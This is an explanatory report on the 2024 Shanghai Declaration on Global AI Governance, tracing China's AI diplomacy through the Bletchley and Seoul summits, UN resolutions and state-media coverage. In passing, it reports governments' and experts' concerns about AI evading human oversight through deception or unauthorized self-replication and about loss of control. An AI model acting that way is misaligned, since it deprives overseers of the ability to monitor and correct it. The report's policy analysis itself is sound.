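# The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (2024)

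## From Xi's 2023 initiative to the July 2024 conference

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a short statement of principle on artificial intelligence (AI), issued on 4 July 2024 at a conference in Shanghai that China's premier, Li Qiang, opened that day. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has five parts, on development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. Most of it consists of pledges in the form "we agree" or "we will", but it doesn't list who "we" are. Many of its ideas were more than eight months old, and Chinese officials had already presented them at a summit in Britain and at the United Nations.

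The World AI Conference (WAIC), a combined forum and trade fair, has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. Central government departments host it jointly with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology and the city government. In 2019, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jack Ma of the e-commerce company Alibaba discussed AI and space travel there. Some of the conference's forums had already covered how to govern AI, but the event's name did not include the word "governance" until 2024.

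### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China set out its position on 18 October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He announced it at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later Zhang, China's ambassador to the UN, sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

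The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of a preamble and eleven paragraphs of proposals. Several concern relations between states. China proposed that all states be equally free to build and use AI, whatever their size, strength or form of government. Suppliers of AI products abroad should obey the receiving country's laws, and nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or meddle in another country's internal affairs. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and objected to disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It wanted AI technologies made public under open-source terms and a larger voice for developing countries, and it supported discussions within the UN about an international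 institution to govern AI.

The other proposals deal with the technology, and much of their content would be unremarkable in a European or American policy paper: risk-based testing and assessment, more explainable systems, protection of personal data, ethical review, and measures against bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. Under the proposals, developers should make sure that AI "always remains under human control". On military uses, China asked only for "a prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries. None of the eleven proposals has a deadline, a budget or a responsible body.

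The Chinese word *anquan*, which recurs in everything that followed, covers both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which is mainly about systems that do harm by accident or against their makers' intentions, from security, which is about attackers or, in politics, threats to the state. In October 2023 the ministry's translators wrote of making AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable"; the English text of the Shanghai Declaration has a nearly identical list of four terms that begins with "safety". Someone reading only the English could take this for a change of policy, when it may be only a different translator's preference.

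The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and official choices between the two sometimes attract notice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review from a Beijing-based organisation that follows the subject, points to a Communist Party meeting held two weeks after the Shanghai conference. The official English translation from that meeting called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", where translators of some earlier documents had preferred "security". Conversely, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, written with fourteen other Chinese institutions, refers in English to the British AI Safety Summit of 2023 as the "Global AI Security Summit". In China, *anquan* also covers more than either English term suggests. According to Concordia AI, developers must put a public chatbot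 through an *anquan* assessment before they can register it, and the questions cover political content that offends "core socialist values" as well as discrimination and commercial violations.

The second term, "controllable", describes AI that stays under control, but Chinese policy documents do not specify whether they mean an engineer's control over how the system behaves, a human user's control over its decisions, or a government's control over what it produces and who supplies it. The initiative's sentence on human control favours the first two readings. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, which also favours them. The registration rules for chatbots are a reason to keep government control as a possible meaning.

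### Chips and supply chains

The complaint about supply chains was clearly aimed at the United States, though the initiative does not name it. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened those rules in October 2023, in the same week as Xi's announcement. Developers train large AI models on thousands of these chips, so a country that cannot buy them has to use weaker hardware, build its own, or smuggle them in. The US government said the controls protected national security. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its co-authors saw them as a way "to maintain the US's leading position in AI", and argued against turning chips and critical software into "tools for geopolitical games among a few countries".

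On 21 June 2024, two weeks before the Shanghai conference, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. This context makes the recurring Chinese language about barriers, discrimination and exclusive groups easier to understand. The Shanghai Declaration omitted the earlier explicit protest against coercive measures and, on this point, pledged only to "avoid technical barriers".

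### Bletchley and Seoul

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attended. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. It describes them as "countries represented", though people commonly say that China signed the declaration.

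The Bletchley text is about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the best then in existence. The participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and they worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the companies that build the most powerful systems. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on those risks, which could differ from country to country. One sentence welcomed help for developing countries. The emphasis was quite different in Xi's initiative, where equality between states matters at least as much as what a model might do.

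Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, supplied the missing emphasis at the summit. He said that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported, closely echoing a line in the initiative. The Chinese delegation also urged more representation for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) thought China's presence mattered but saw open questions about its cooperation with the United States.

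At the follow-up summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, national leaders met online on the first day, without China. The South Korean president's office said that China did not plan to join that session and would send a representative the next day (Michigan Public, 2024). *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley, which suggests that China had not refused to attend the leaders' session.

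On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They went further than the Bletchley participants had. They planned to work out thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would count as severe without countermeasures, and gave two examples of relevant abilities: meaningfully helping non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or unauthorized self-replication. They also wanted their national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to share methods and data.

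The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese representatives took part in the day's discussions on safety, but gives no reason why China did not join the Seoul statement. China may have stayed out because it had no national AI safety institute to bring into the arrangement, and because its government had been arguing that such work belonged at the UN, but this is a guess. Two facts count against reading its absence as a rejection of AI safety as a whole. Brazil and Ireland, both on the Bletchley list, are also missing from the Seoul one, and a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments at the same summit.

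### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind its members, took up the subject between the two summits and again after the second. The United States proposed the first resolution. On 14 March 2024, it and several dozen other governments, not including China, announced their support for the American draft in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China among 123 co-sponsors besides the United States, and Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined "at the last minute".

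In this resolution, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), the Assembly asked for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". It said states should encourage developers to look for risks before they release a system, let users and outsiders report faults and misuse afterwards, label AI-generated content where feasible, and protect personal data. It also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. The American government put particular weight on the human rights language, which Sullivan (2024) called critical in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The resolution's list of decisions begins with the gap between rich and poor countries, and it also covers technology transfer and training, but not military AI.

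China's resolution, on "capacity building", followed on 1 July. The phrase is UN jargon for helping poorer countries acquire the means to do something themselves, in this case the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages member states, particularly richer ones, to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", a condition that leaves the technology's owner free to refuse. It also calls for more financing and for training data in more languages, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries. Like the American resolution, it covers only civilian uses, but it has far less on testing. It sets no sums or dates for the assistance.

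China made some concessions in the wording. The text does not include "controllable", and China's diplomats used the American formula, "safe, secure and trustworthy", and accepted several references to human rights. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), when the draft circulated on 25 June, its sponsors were developing countries such as Algeria, Cuba, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. Six days later it had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States, and the Assembly adopted it, again by consensus.

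Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, gave reporters two reasons for the initiative, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He said the AI gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening, and China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The second reason went further than the resolution, which supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation but only "an important role" in building AI capacity. At the same briefing, Fu called the American and Chinese resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its help, but he also criticized the Treasury's investment rule. He said China did not think such measures fitted the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" that the Assembly had just called for.

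ABC News presented the vote as two rivals cooperating on first steps, while Bloomberg presented it as a "largely symbolic" round in a contest over who writes the rules. Both readings have some merit. Each government sponsored the other's resolution, but neither made any domestic concessions by doing so, and the chip controls did not change.

Fu explained why China wanted a resolution, but not why the Assembly adopted it three days before the Shanghai conference opened. The Communist Party's main newspaper linked the two events afterwards. On 9 July, People's Daily Online (2024) called the conference an important step in carrying out Xi's initiative and said the UN resolution embodied the initiative's core principles. It also took the vote as proof that "small yard, high fence", American officials' phrase for tight controls on a narrow range of technologies, was out of step with the times.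 The article is good evidence of how Beijing wanted the sequence to look, but it does little to show that anyone had planned the dates.

### The conference in July 2024

China still had no gathering of its own comparable to Bletchley and Seoul. For the 2024 edition, held from 4 to 6 July, the organisers lengthened the English name to "World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" and chose the theme "Governing AI for Good and for All". They also made governance one of three main forums, alongside industry and science. A ministerial roundtable of more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, according to Concordia AI. The Shanghai government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reports that about 1,000 representatives from China and abroad attended the opening, including Luís Roberto Barroso, chief justice of Brazil's Supreme Court,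 and Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who then headed the New Development Bank, a lender founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

Concordia AI also counted the forums on AI safety and governance, which rose from 10 out of 133 in 2023 (about 7.5 per cent) to 15 out of 107 in 2024 (14 per cent). These figures are a rough guide, since Concordia AI decided what to count and ran one of the forums itself. Speakers at the safety sessions included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He proposed pursuing "provably safe" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities whose safety could be demonstrated mathematically. Most of the exhibitors were Chinese, with Tesla and Qualcomm among the few foreign companies.

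## 4 July 2024: what the declaration says and who stands behind it

Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and so the city's most senior official, released the declaration at the conference's opening ceremony. The English text from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office begins with two paragraphs on AI's promise and challenges. Nineteen paragraphs of pledges and appeals follow: seven on development, five on safety, three on governance, and two each on public participation and social well-being.

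*Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024) quotes Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institute for International Studies, who thought it rare for an AI initiative to put development before security. In Xi's initiative of October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had called for "equal emphasis" on the two. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024), by contrast, describes the declaration as stressing safety and ethics and proposing "concrete strategies" for cooperation. Lu is right about the order, but two of the three governance paragraphs also concern testing and accountability, so development and security get about equal space. "Concrete strategies" overstates the detail in the declaration, whose firmest promises tend to be its vaguest. It uses "we will establish" for "cooperation platforms" and "cooperation mechanisms"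 without saying who would run them, and the weaker "we encourage countries" for its most specific proposal, testing AI according to its level of risk.

### Development

Much of the part on development lists aims that no government would dispute: more research, more AI in hospitals, schools, farms and factories, more trained specialists, and attention to the effect on jobs. The drafters would start with manufacturing, logistics and mining. Taken literally, four clauses would require much more of a government or company.

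The declaration includes a pledge to "avoid technical barriers". In trade law, technical barriers are product standards and approval procedures that keep imports out, and a government that understood the clause this way would accept foreign test certificates and adopt international standards. Chinese state media understood it more broadly. *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the clause in the same passage that condemns "small yard, high fence" and the use of technological monopolies and sanctions to hold others back. On that reading, the United States would have to lift its controls on AI chips. China would also have to lift restrictions, in place since 2020, on exports of certain technologies, including recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses. The same sentence of the declaration has a pledge to promote "fair distribution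 of AI infrastructure", which would mean placing data centres where people lack them, not only where people pay for them. The declaration does not specify who would bear the cost, and it makes no exception for patents or trade secrets.

The opposition to "discriminatory and exclusive data training" is harder to interpret. It could be about bias, which would require developers to check whether their training data led a model to treat some ethnic groups or languages worse than others. It could also be about access, which would make it an objection to exclusive licences between publishers and AI companies, and to datasets closed to developers from particular countries. "Exclusive" fits the second reading better, while "discriminatory" fits both. The same paragraph supports a "free and orderly" flow of data "in accordance with the law", which leaves all existing restrictions on data exports in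 place, including China's.

The Shanghai Declaration also calls on all countries to ensure "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" in developing and using AI. Equal rules would prohibit any export regime that treats buyers differently by nationality. Equal opportunities would cost far more, because countries without reliable electricity would need new power stations before they could do much to train large models, whatever the rules. The declaration's next paragraph encourages each country to write AI laws to suit its own conditions. This is compatible with "equal rules" only if the phrase means international rules that apply to all countries alike, but the declaration does not define it.

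Under the fourth clause, suppliers should obey the laws of the country that receives their products and respect its economic and social system, its religious and cultural traditions and its values. Companies already have to obey local law. A Chinese developer in Europe must follow European data protection law, and an American one in China would have to pass the political content checks for chatbots. Respect for values would go further, and it isn't clear who decides what a country's values are. A chatbot that answers questions about a persecuted religion frankly may offend the government but serve some of its citizens. The clause also mentions "applicable international law", which includes human rights treaties for the states that have joined them, but the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the declaration's English text, and the only rights the text mentions are those of countries.

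### Safety

The part on safety begins with data security and privacy. It also names hacking and malware, the manipulation of public opinion, disinformation, the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and the theft or illegal use of personal information. These are all things that people do with AI or to data. Apart from a general reference to "AI risks", it does not mention systems that cause harm by themselves. Of these risks, Concordia AI's summary of the declaration in its review of the year picked out only the misuse of AI for hacking and by terrorists.

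This part has the most specific proposals in the declaration. One is to make data protection policies interoperable, so that a company that satisfies the rules in one country can move personal data to another without repeating the compliance process. Another is to develop AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced". Read literally, this would require a developer to open its system to inspection (the drafters did not say by whom), watch how it behaves in use, and keep records that would let someone later reconstruct what happened. In 2024 nobody could fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer, so "traced" could at most mean logs, labels and documentation.

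The Shanghai Declaration also encourages countries to set up testing by risk level, ethical review of science and technology, and "agile" codes of conduct for industry. It lists no risk levels and does not say what should happen to a system that fails its test. China had already started on much of this at home. Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), an article from the overseas edition of the People's Daily, mentions China's interim rules on generative AI from July 2023, its trial measures for ethical review, and a March 2024 technical document on the security of generative AI services. China would therefore have had to change little to follow the proposals, though it also had some practical experience with such measures.

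The declaration mentions human control only indirectly. It calls for using AI to guard against the risks of AI "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", and it twice lists controllability among the qualities AI should have. Xi's earlier initiative went further and called for AI to always remain under human control. That demand is missing from the declaration, but it is in the chair's statement from the conference two years later, Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026).

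### Compared with Bletchley

The Shanghai Declaration shares much general language about benefits for all with the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published, but the two texts differ on most specifics.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Shanghai, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mainly "frontier" general-purpose models | AI in general |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Absent, though "controllability" is an aim |
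| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Unprecedented challenges" |
| Biological risk | Biotechnology is an area of special concern | Absent |
| Hacking and disinformation | Both present | Both present |
| Terrorists and criminals | Only "intentional misuse" in general | Named |
| Military use | Absent | Absent |
| Developers' duties | "Particularly strong responsibility" for makers of the most powerful systems | Industry self-discipline and general accountability |
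| Human rights | Present | Absent |
| Developing countries | Support for capacity building | More voice, technology transfer, shared infrastructure |
| Where to cooperate | Existing forums and further summits | The UN as "main channel" |
| Next step | A research network and a meeting in 2024 | None |
| Participants | 28 countries and the EU | None listed |

The most serious dangers in the Bletchley text are thus missing from the Shanghai one, although people in Shanghai were aware of them. *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* (Shi, 2024) reports that a conference forum on governing frontier AI, held the day the declaration came out, discussed loss of control as one of the technical challenges. At Concordia AI's own forum the next day (Concordia AI, 2024), Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, spoke of loss of control and of existential risks from artificial general intelligence,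 and Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, referred to the Bletchley Declaration in his opening remarks. Even the Xinhua commentary by Yu and colleagues quotes Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who warned that if AI ran out of control, the conflict would no longer be between countries but between silicon-based and carbon-based life.

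The subject was therefore open for discussion, but it was either cut from the declaration or never included. One possible reason is the intended audience. Governments without advanced AI may care more about access and fraud than about the behaviour of models that only a few companies can build. Another is that the drafters worked from Xi's initiative, which does not mention catastrophic harm or biological weapons either. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

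The omission of military use looks more deliberate. *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Chinese text of Xi's initiative, calls for stopping terrorists, extremists and transnational crime groups from misusing AI, and in the next sentence asks for prudence in military uses. The Shanghai drafters kept the list of groups almost word for word but dropped the sentence on military uses. They may have thought it out of place at a conference full of companies. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention military use either.

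The Bletchley text had no budget or penalties either, though its participants did at least plan a next step.

### Governance, the public and capacity building

The Shanghai Declaration calls for a worldwide AI governance mechanism with the UN as its "main channel", but doesn't say what the mechanism should do. A government that followed the declaration would take its main negotiations to the UN and treat smaller gatherings, such as the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, as secondary. The only practical commitment on governance is to share "policies and practices" for testing, assessing, certifying and regulating AI with international organisations and professional institutes. A regulator could act on that by publishing its test methods. The pledge on accountability is too general to show who should be responsible for what.

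The fourth part commits more definitely to setting up public consultations and social surveys so that the public takes part in "decision-making on AI". Any government could do this, and an observer could check whether it had. But a government could run a survey and ignore the answers, and the declaration sets no minimum for how much influence the public should have. The rest of the fourth part is about teaching people how AI works and what its dangers are. The fifth lists good uses of AI, from biodiversity to care for the elderly, without targets.

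The declaration doesn't mention China's resolution on capacity building, which the UN had adopted three days before. The phrase "capacity building" doesn't occur in the declaration's English text, though it does in the Bletchley Declaration. Li Qiang used the phrase on the morning of 4 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024).

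Capacity building is one rather loose strand of the declaration. A good part of its substance appears under other names: infrastructure, technology transfer, training, shared standards and joint datasets. The declaration also welcomes more cooperation between rich and poor countries and among poor ones. But it mentions "developing countries" only once, in the call for them to have a greater voice in governance. The clauses on training and technology transfer apply to all countries, so a project between two rich countries would satisfy them as well as a project in a poor one would. The UN resolution, though weak, at least encouraged richer states to help poorer ones.

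China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reports that Gerd Müller, the head of the UN Industrial Development Organization, announced a more tangible project at the same ceremony, a centre in Shanghai to help developing countries in particular learn from Chinese manufacturing and AI. The declaration does not mention the centre.

### The Chinese wording

Newspapers quoted several passages of the declaration in Chinese, and most closely match the English. The passage on openness is an exception. In the Chinese text, which is identical in Huanqiu and in Yu and colleagues, the sentence about platforms, technology transfer and barriers has no subject and begins "establish cooperation platforms". Chinese writers often omit the subject, but the English sentence required one, so the translators wrote "We will establish". That made the sentence a promise, though the Chinese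 can also be read as a general exhortation. The translators also turned "openness and sharing" into "openness and shared benefit", which offers less to anyone who hoped for the technology itself and not just some of the gains from it.

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which affects the whole part on safety. The translators headed it "Maintaining AI safety" but wrote "security" where the subject is data, networks or computer systems. The standard Chinese terms for data security and cybersecurity both contain *anquan*, so a Chinese reader would find nothing odd in a section on AI *anquan* that begins with the protection of data. In English, most of the section would be described as security.

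Official English wording varied between "security" and "safe" even on the day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used both in its summary of Li's speech, referring to the "security and governance of AI" and to AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". China Daily quoted Chen as giving the declaration's aim as the "development and security of AI".

### Who "we" are

Accounts of who issued the declaration differ. The foreign ministry wrote that the conference issued it, China Daily that the city released it, and Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, that Chen announced it. These can all be true, because Chen runs the city and the city co-hosts the conference, but they don't establish whom Chen was speaking for. In *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, a report for the Shanghai news site SHINE, Zhu (2024) described the declaration as "representing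 China's stance". Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) attributed the declaration's contents directly to China.

The declaration's "we" has three main possible meanings. The narrowest is the hosts, which were nine ministries and agencies together with the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024). A wider one is the governments at the ministerial roundtable. The widest is everyone who came, which the city put at more than 1,300 "influential figures" from over 50 countries in *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024).

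The declaration's "we" most plausibly means the Chinese hosts, writing in the style of a joint communiqué and hoping that others would associate themselves with it. In the closing paragraph, "we" look forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists, industry and others around the world. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reports that Chen repeated this appeal at the ceremony. It would be strange for governments that had just adopted a text to wait for governments to respond to it, although the appeal may have been meant for those that were absent. Other wording suggests a group of governments. "We agree" and "jointly" imply several parties, and nobody could strengthen "the interoperability of data and information protection policies of different countries" without governments.

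The timing also fits this, though it proves little. Chen released the declaration at the opening ceremony, before the delegates had held most of their discussions, so they cannot have drafted it in those sessions. But governments often settle such texts in advance, and Britain also published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of its summit. Britain did, however, name the countries behind it. The Shanghai organisers do not appear to have published a draft, a list of authors or an account of any consultation. The closest thing to a drafting history is Cai's remark that the declaration was meant to extend and implement Xi's initiative. The law firm Akin's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* describes the declaration in nearly the same terms.

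Chinese newspapers soon reported broad support. A report on the same page as Shi's article in Shanghai's Wenhui Daily said the declaration had won "wide recognition", and by mid-July Huanqiu was reporting a positive response from all quarters. Neither report named a government or company that had endorsed it. The Wenhui Daily did report high praise from Müller, Rousseff and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, but they were praising China's proposals on AI governance in general, which falls short of accepting the obligations in a particular text.

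The declaration is not a treaty. It has no parties, signatories or date of entry into force, and states took on no legal duty by attending the conference. Politically, it binds the Chinese authorities most, because they released it, translated it and presented it as China's position. Even they would find it hard to break, since it sets no deadline, budget, implementing body or review date. The declaration states only that implementation "requires our joint efforts". It also has no procedure for governments to join later. New Zealand, by comparison, joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the UK government added a note of this to the text.

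## July to September 2024: Li Qiang's address and the message to foreign audiences

Li Qiang spoke at the ceremony where Chen released the declaration. The main record of the speech is an official summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted late that evening. No full transcript appears to be public. Some of Li's speeches are published in full. For example, the World Economic Forum's profile page *Li Qiang* has the complete Chinese text of Li's speech at the forum's meeting in Dalian nine days earlier.

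Journalists quoted several lines that are not in the readout. *China calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), an AFP report published by TRT World, says Li asked countries for "more open mindsets" and told them to pool their different strengths in technology, data and markets. Anadolu Agency's *Chinese Premier warns* (2024), which draws partly on the South China Morning Post, says he called AI the "common wealth of mankind" and said that about 2.5 billion people were still offline. A South Korean report, The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Premier*, gives the same figure, so Li very probably mentioned it.

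Reports differ on Li's exact wording about the risks of AI. AFP quoted him as saying that "no country can be an exception", Anadolu that no country "can stay out of it", and the Korean outlet The Asia Business Daily that no country "can avoid this". AFP put the line next to a call for global regulation, where it sounds like a demand that everyone take part. The Korean version is closer to a warning that nobody is immune. It is hard to choose between these versions without a transcript.

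China Daily's editorial of 5 July, *AI must be harnessed to serve the greater good* (2024), quotes Li as warning that a fragmented approach to AI "is not going to benefit anybody". This quotation deserves more caution because it appears in neither the readout nor the agency reports. The translation on the newspaper's Chinese website, which Huanqiu carried two days later, replaced it with the three proposals from the official summary. The words may have been another speaker's, or the translators may have preferred approved wording.

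### Three proposals

In the readout, Li first proposed closer cooperation on innovation, with countries doing joint research, letting data cross borders, trading freely in equipment, connecting their infrastructure and keeping supply chains stable. His second proposal, "inclusive development", meant helping developing countries build capacity, widening access to networks, computing power and data, and offering small companies and ordinary people AI services that are cheap and easy to start using. On governance, he wanted countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards and to set up "an international mechanism with universal participation". The readout gives no sums of money or dates for these proposals.

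Li's biggest addition to the declaration is free trade in equipment. The declaration mentions neither equipment nor supply chains and only asks countries to avoid technical barriers. AI chips and the machines that make them are equipment in any ordinary sense, so the United States would have to lift its export controls to comply. Li does not name the United States in the readout, but AFP reported as context that Washington had revoked some chip export licences that spring after the Chinese company Huawei unveiled a computer with an Intel AI chip. A promise of stable supply chains would also have affected China, which had required export licences since August 2023 for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

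Li also went further than the declaration on data. The declaration supports data flows that are "orderly" and "in accordance with the law", but the readout includes neither condition. The declaration also has no counterpart to his proposal for cheap services. That proposal suited Chinese developers, who had begun a price war over access to their models in May 2024, but low prices would also help small businesses in cities such as Nairobi, whatever the sellers' motives.

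The address covers safety in much less detail than the declaration. The readout lists law, security, employment and ethics as areas where AI brings new challenges, but it does not mention hackers, disinformation, terrorists or stolen personal data, all of which the declaration names. It also omits risk-based testing, traceable systems, public consultation and the clause on respecting the laws and values of the country that buys the technology. More surprisingly, Li credits China with a UN resolution but, unlike the declaration, does not describe the UN as the main channel for governing AI. A "mechanism with universal participation" could be a UN body or a separate one, of the kind Li proposed a year later. Because the readout is a summary, these gaps are weak evidence of what Li did not say, but they do show what the ministry thought worth publishing.

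### The red line at Davos

Li had spoken more bluntly about control at Davos in January. Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reports that he said people must control machines, not the other way round, and that AI needs a red line that nobody crosses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* places these remarks in a long reply to a question about China's role in governing AI, after a prepared speech on rebuilding trust between countries (World Economic Forum, *Davos 2024*, 2024), but AFP's report in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder places the red line in the speech itself.

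It is not quite clear what Li meant by a red line. Concordia AI's review of the year equates it with human control. In AFP's quotation, Li says that AI must be guided towards human progress and that there must therefore be a red line, but neither the quotation nor Caixin's report defines it. Li announced no new policy at Davos, Concordia AI noted, but he praised the Shanghai conference and the city's expert committee on AI ethics. He had led Shanghai from 2017 to 2022, so he was in charge when the conference began.

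The red line no longer appeared in the readout or news reports of Li's Shanghai address. Li asked for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable" and serves humanity's basic interests. These are qualities to aim for rather than a prohibition, and "controllable" doesn't specify who should have control. The omission does not show that China had changed its mind. At the same conference, the science minister, Yin Hejun, called for AI to be "always subject to human oversight", according to an English feature Xinhua published on 6 July. More likely, Li's address was mainly about trade and development and left this subject to others.

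### The guests in the readout

The ministry named three of the roughly 1,000 people at the ceremony: Barroso, Rousseff and Müller. Two are Brazilian, and two ran institutions that finance or promote development, which fits the address's emphasis on poorer countries. None was a foreign government minister. But officials did not explain the choice, and the ministry may just have listed the most senior foreigners present. It left out company executives such as Sassine Ghazi, head of the American chip-design software firm Synopsys, who appears in China Daily's report of the ceremony.

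### One speech, many outlets

Foreign readers could find the declaration's English text on the Shanghai government's website and, according to New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024), on the foreign ministry's. The State Council Information Office, which handles much of China's publicity abroad, does not appear to have posted it. The State Council's English portal carried a report from the news agency Xinhua, *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024), which gives the titles of Li's three proposals but not their contents and mentions the declaration in one sentence.

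That report was republished more widely than the readout. CGTN (2024), the international arm of Chinese state television, ran most of it under the same headline, and ANKASAM (2024), a Turkish think tank, reposted it. The English edition of Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, based *Premier Li calls for global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2024) on it. The four publications therefore give roughly one account. The report may also have spread an error. The ministry counted about 1,000 people "including foreign guests", but Xinhua's English version had "about 1,000 foreign guests, representatives from international organizations", and so on, which would lead a hurried reader to think the audience was far more international.

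The table covers the main official and state media pieces in English, and one article by a Chinese scholar.

| Date (2024) | Source and likely readers | Stressed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs; diplomats and journalists | Li's proposals in full | The declaration's contents |
| 4 July | Xinhua and CGTN; general foreign readers | China's record on AI | Data, equipment and supply chains; the declaration's contents |
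| 4 July | Global Times; general foreign readers | China as a great power; new products | The declaration; details of the proposals |
| 5 July | China Daily news report; foreign residents and business | Supply chains; fair conditions for developing AI | Data flows and equipment trade; the declaration's contents |
| 5 July | China Daily editorial; the same readers | China's leadership; the gap between rich and poor | The declaration; equipment trade |
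| 6 July | Xinhua feature, also on the Belt and Road portal; partner countries | Ethics, human oversight, developing countries | The UN as main channel; testing |
| 7 July | Wu (2024), for CGTN; television viewers | The "AI divide"; work with France | All of the declaration except its call for cooperation |
| 9 July | People's Daily Online; readers interested in the party's line | Xi's initiative; the UN vote | The declaration |
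| 11 July | China Daily; foreign residents and business | Joint effort; expert opinion | Most specific clauses |
| 13 September | Cai, in East Asia Forum; policy specialists | The UN; openness to all countries; testing by risk | Misuse by criminals; public consultation |

Three of these pieces (Global Times, the China Daily editorial and the People's Daily article) do not mention the declaration, though all three celebrate the UN resolution. This is understandable, since the resolution had a long list of sponsors and no government was known to have signed the declaration. Dai Bing, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, was referring to the resolution when he told a briefing at the conference that China had turned "a Chinese proposal into an international consensus".

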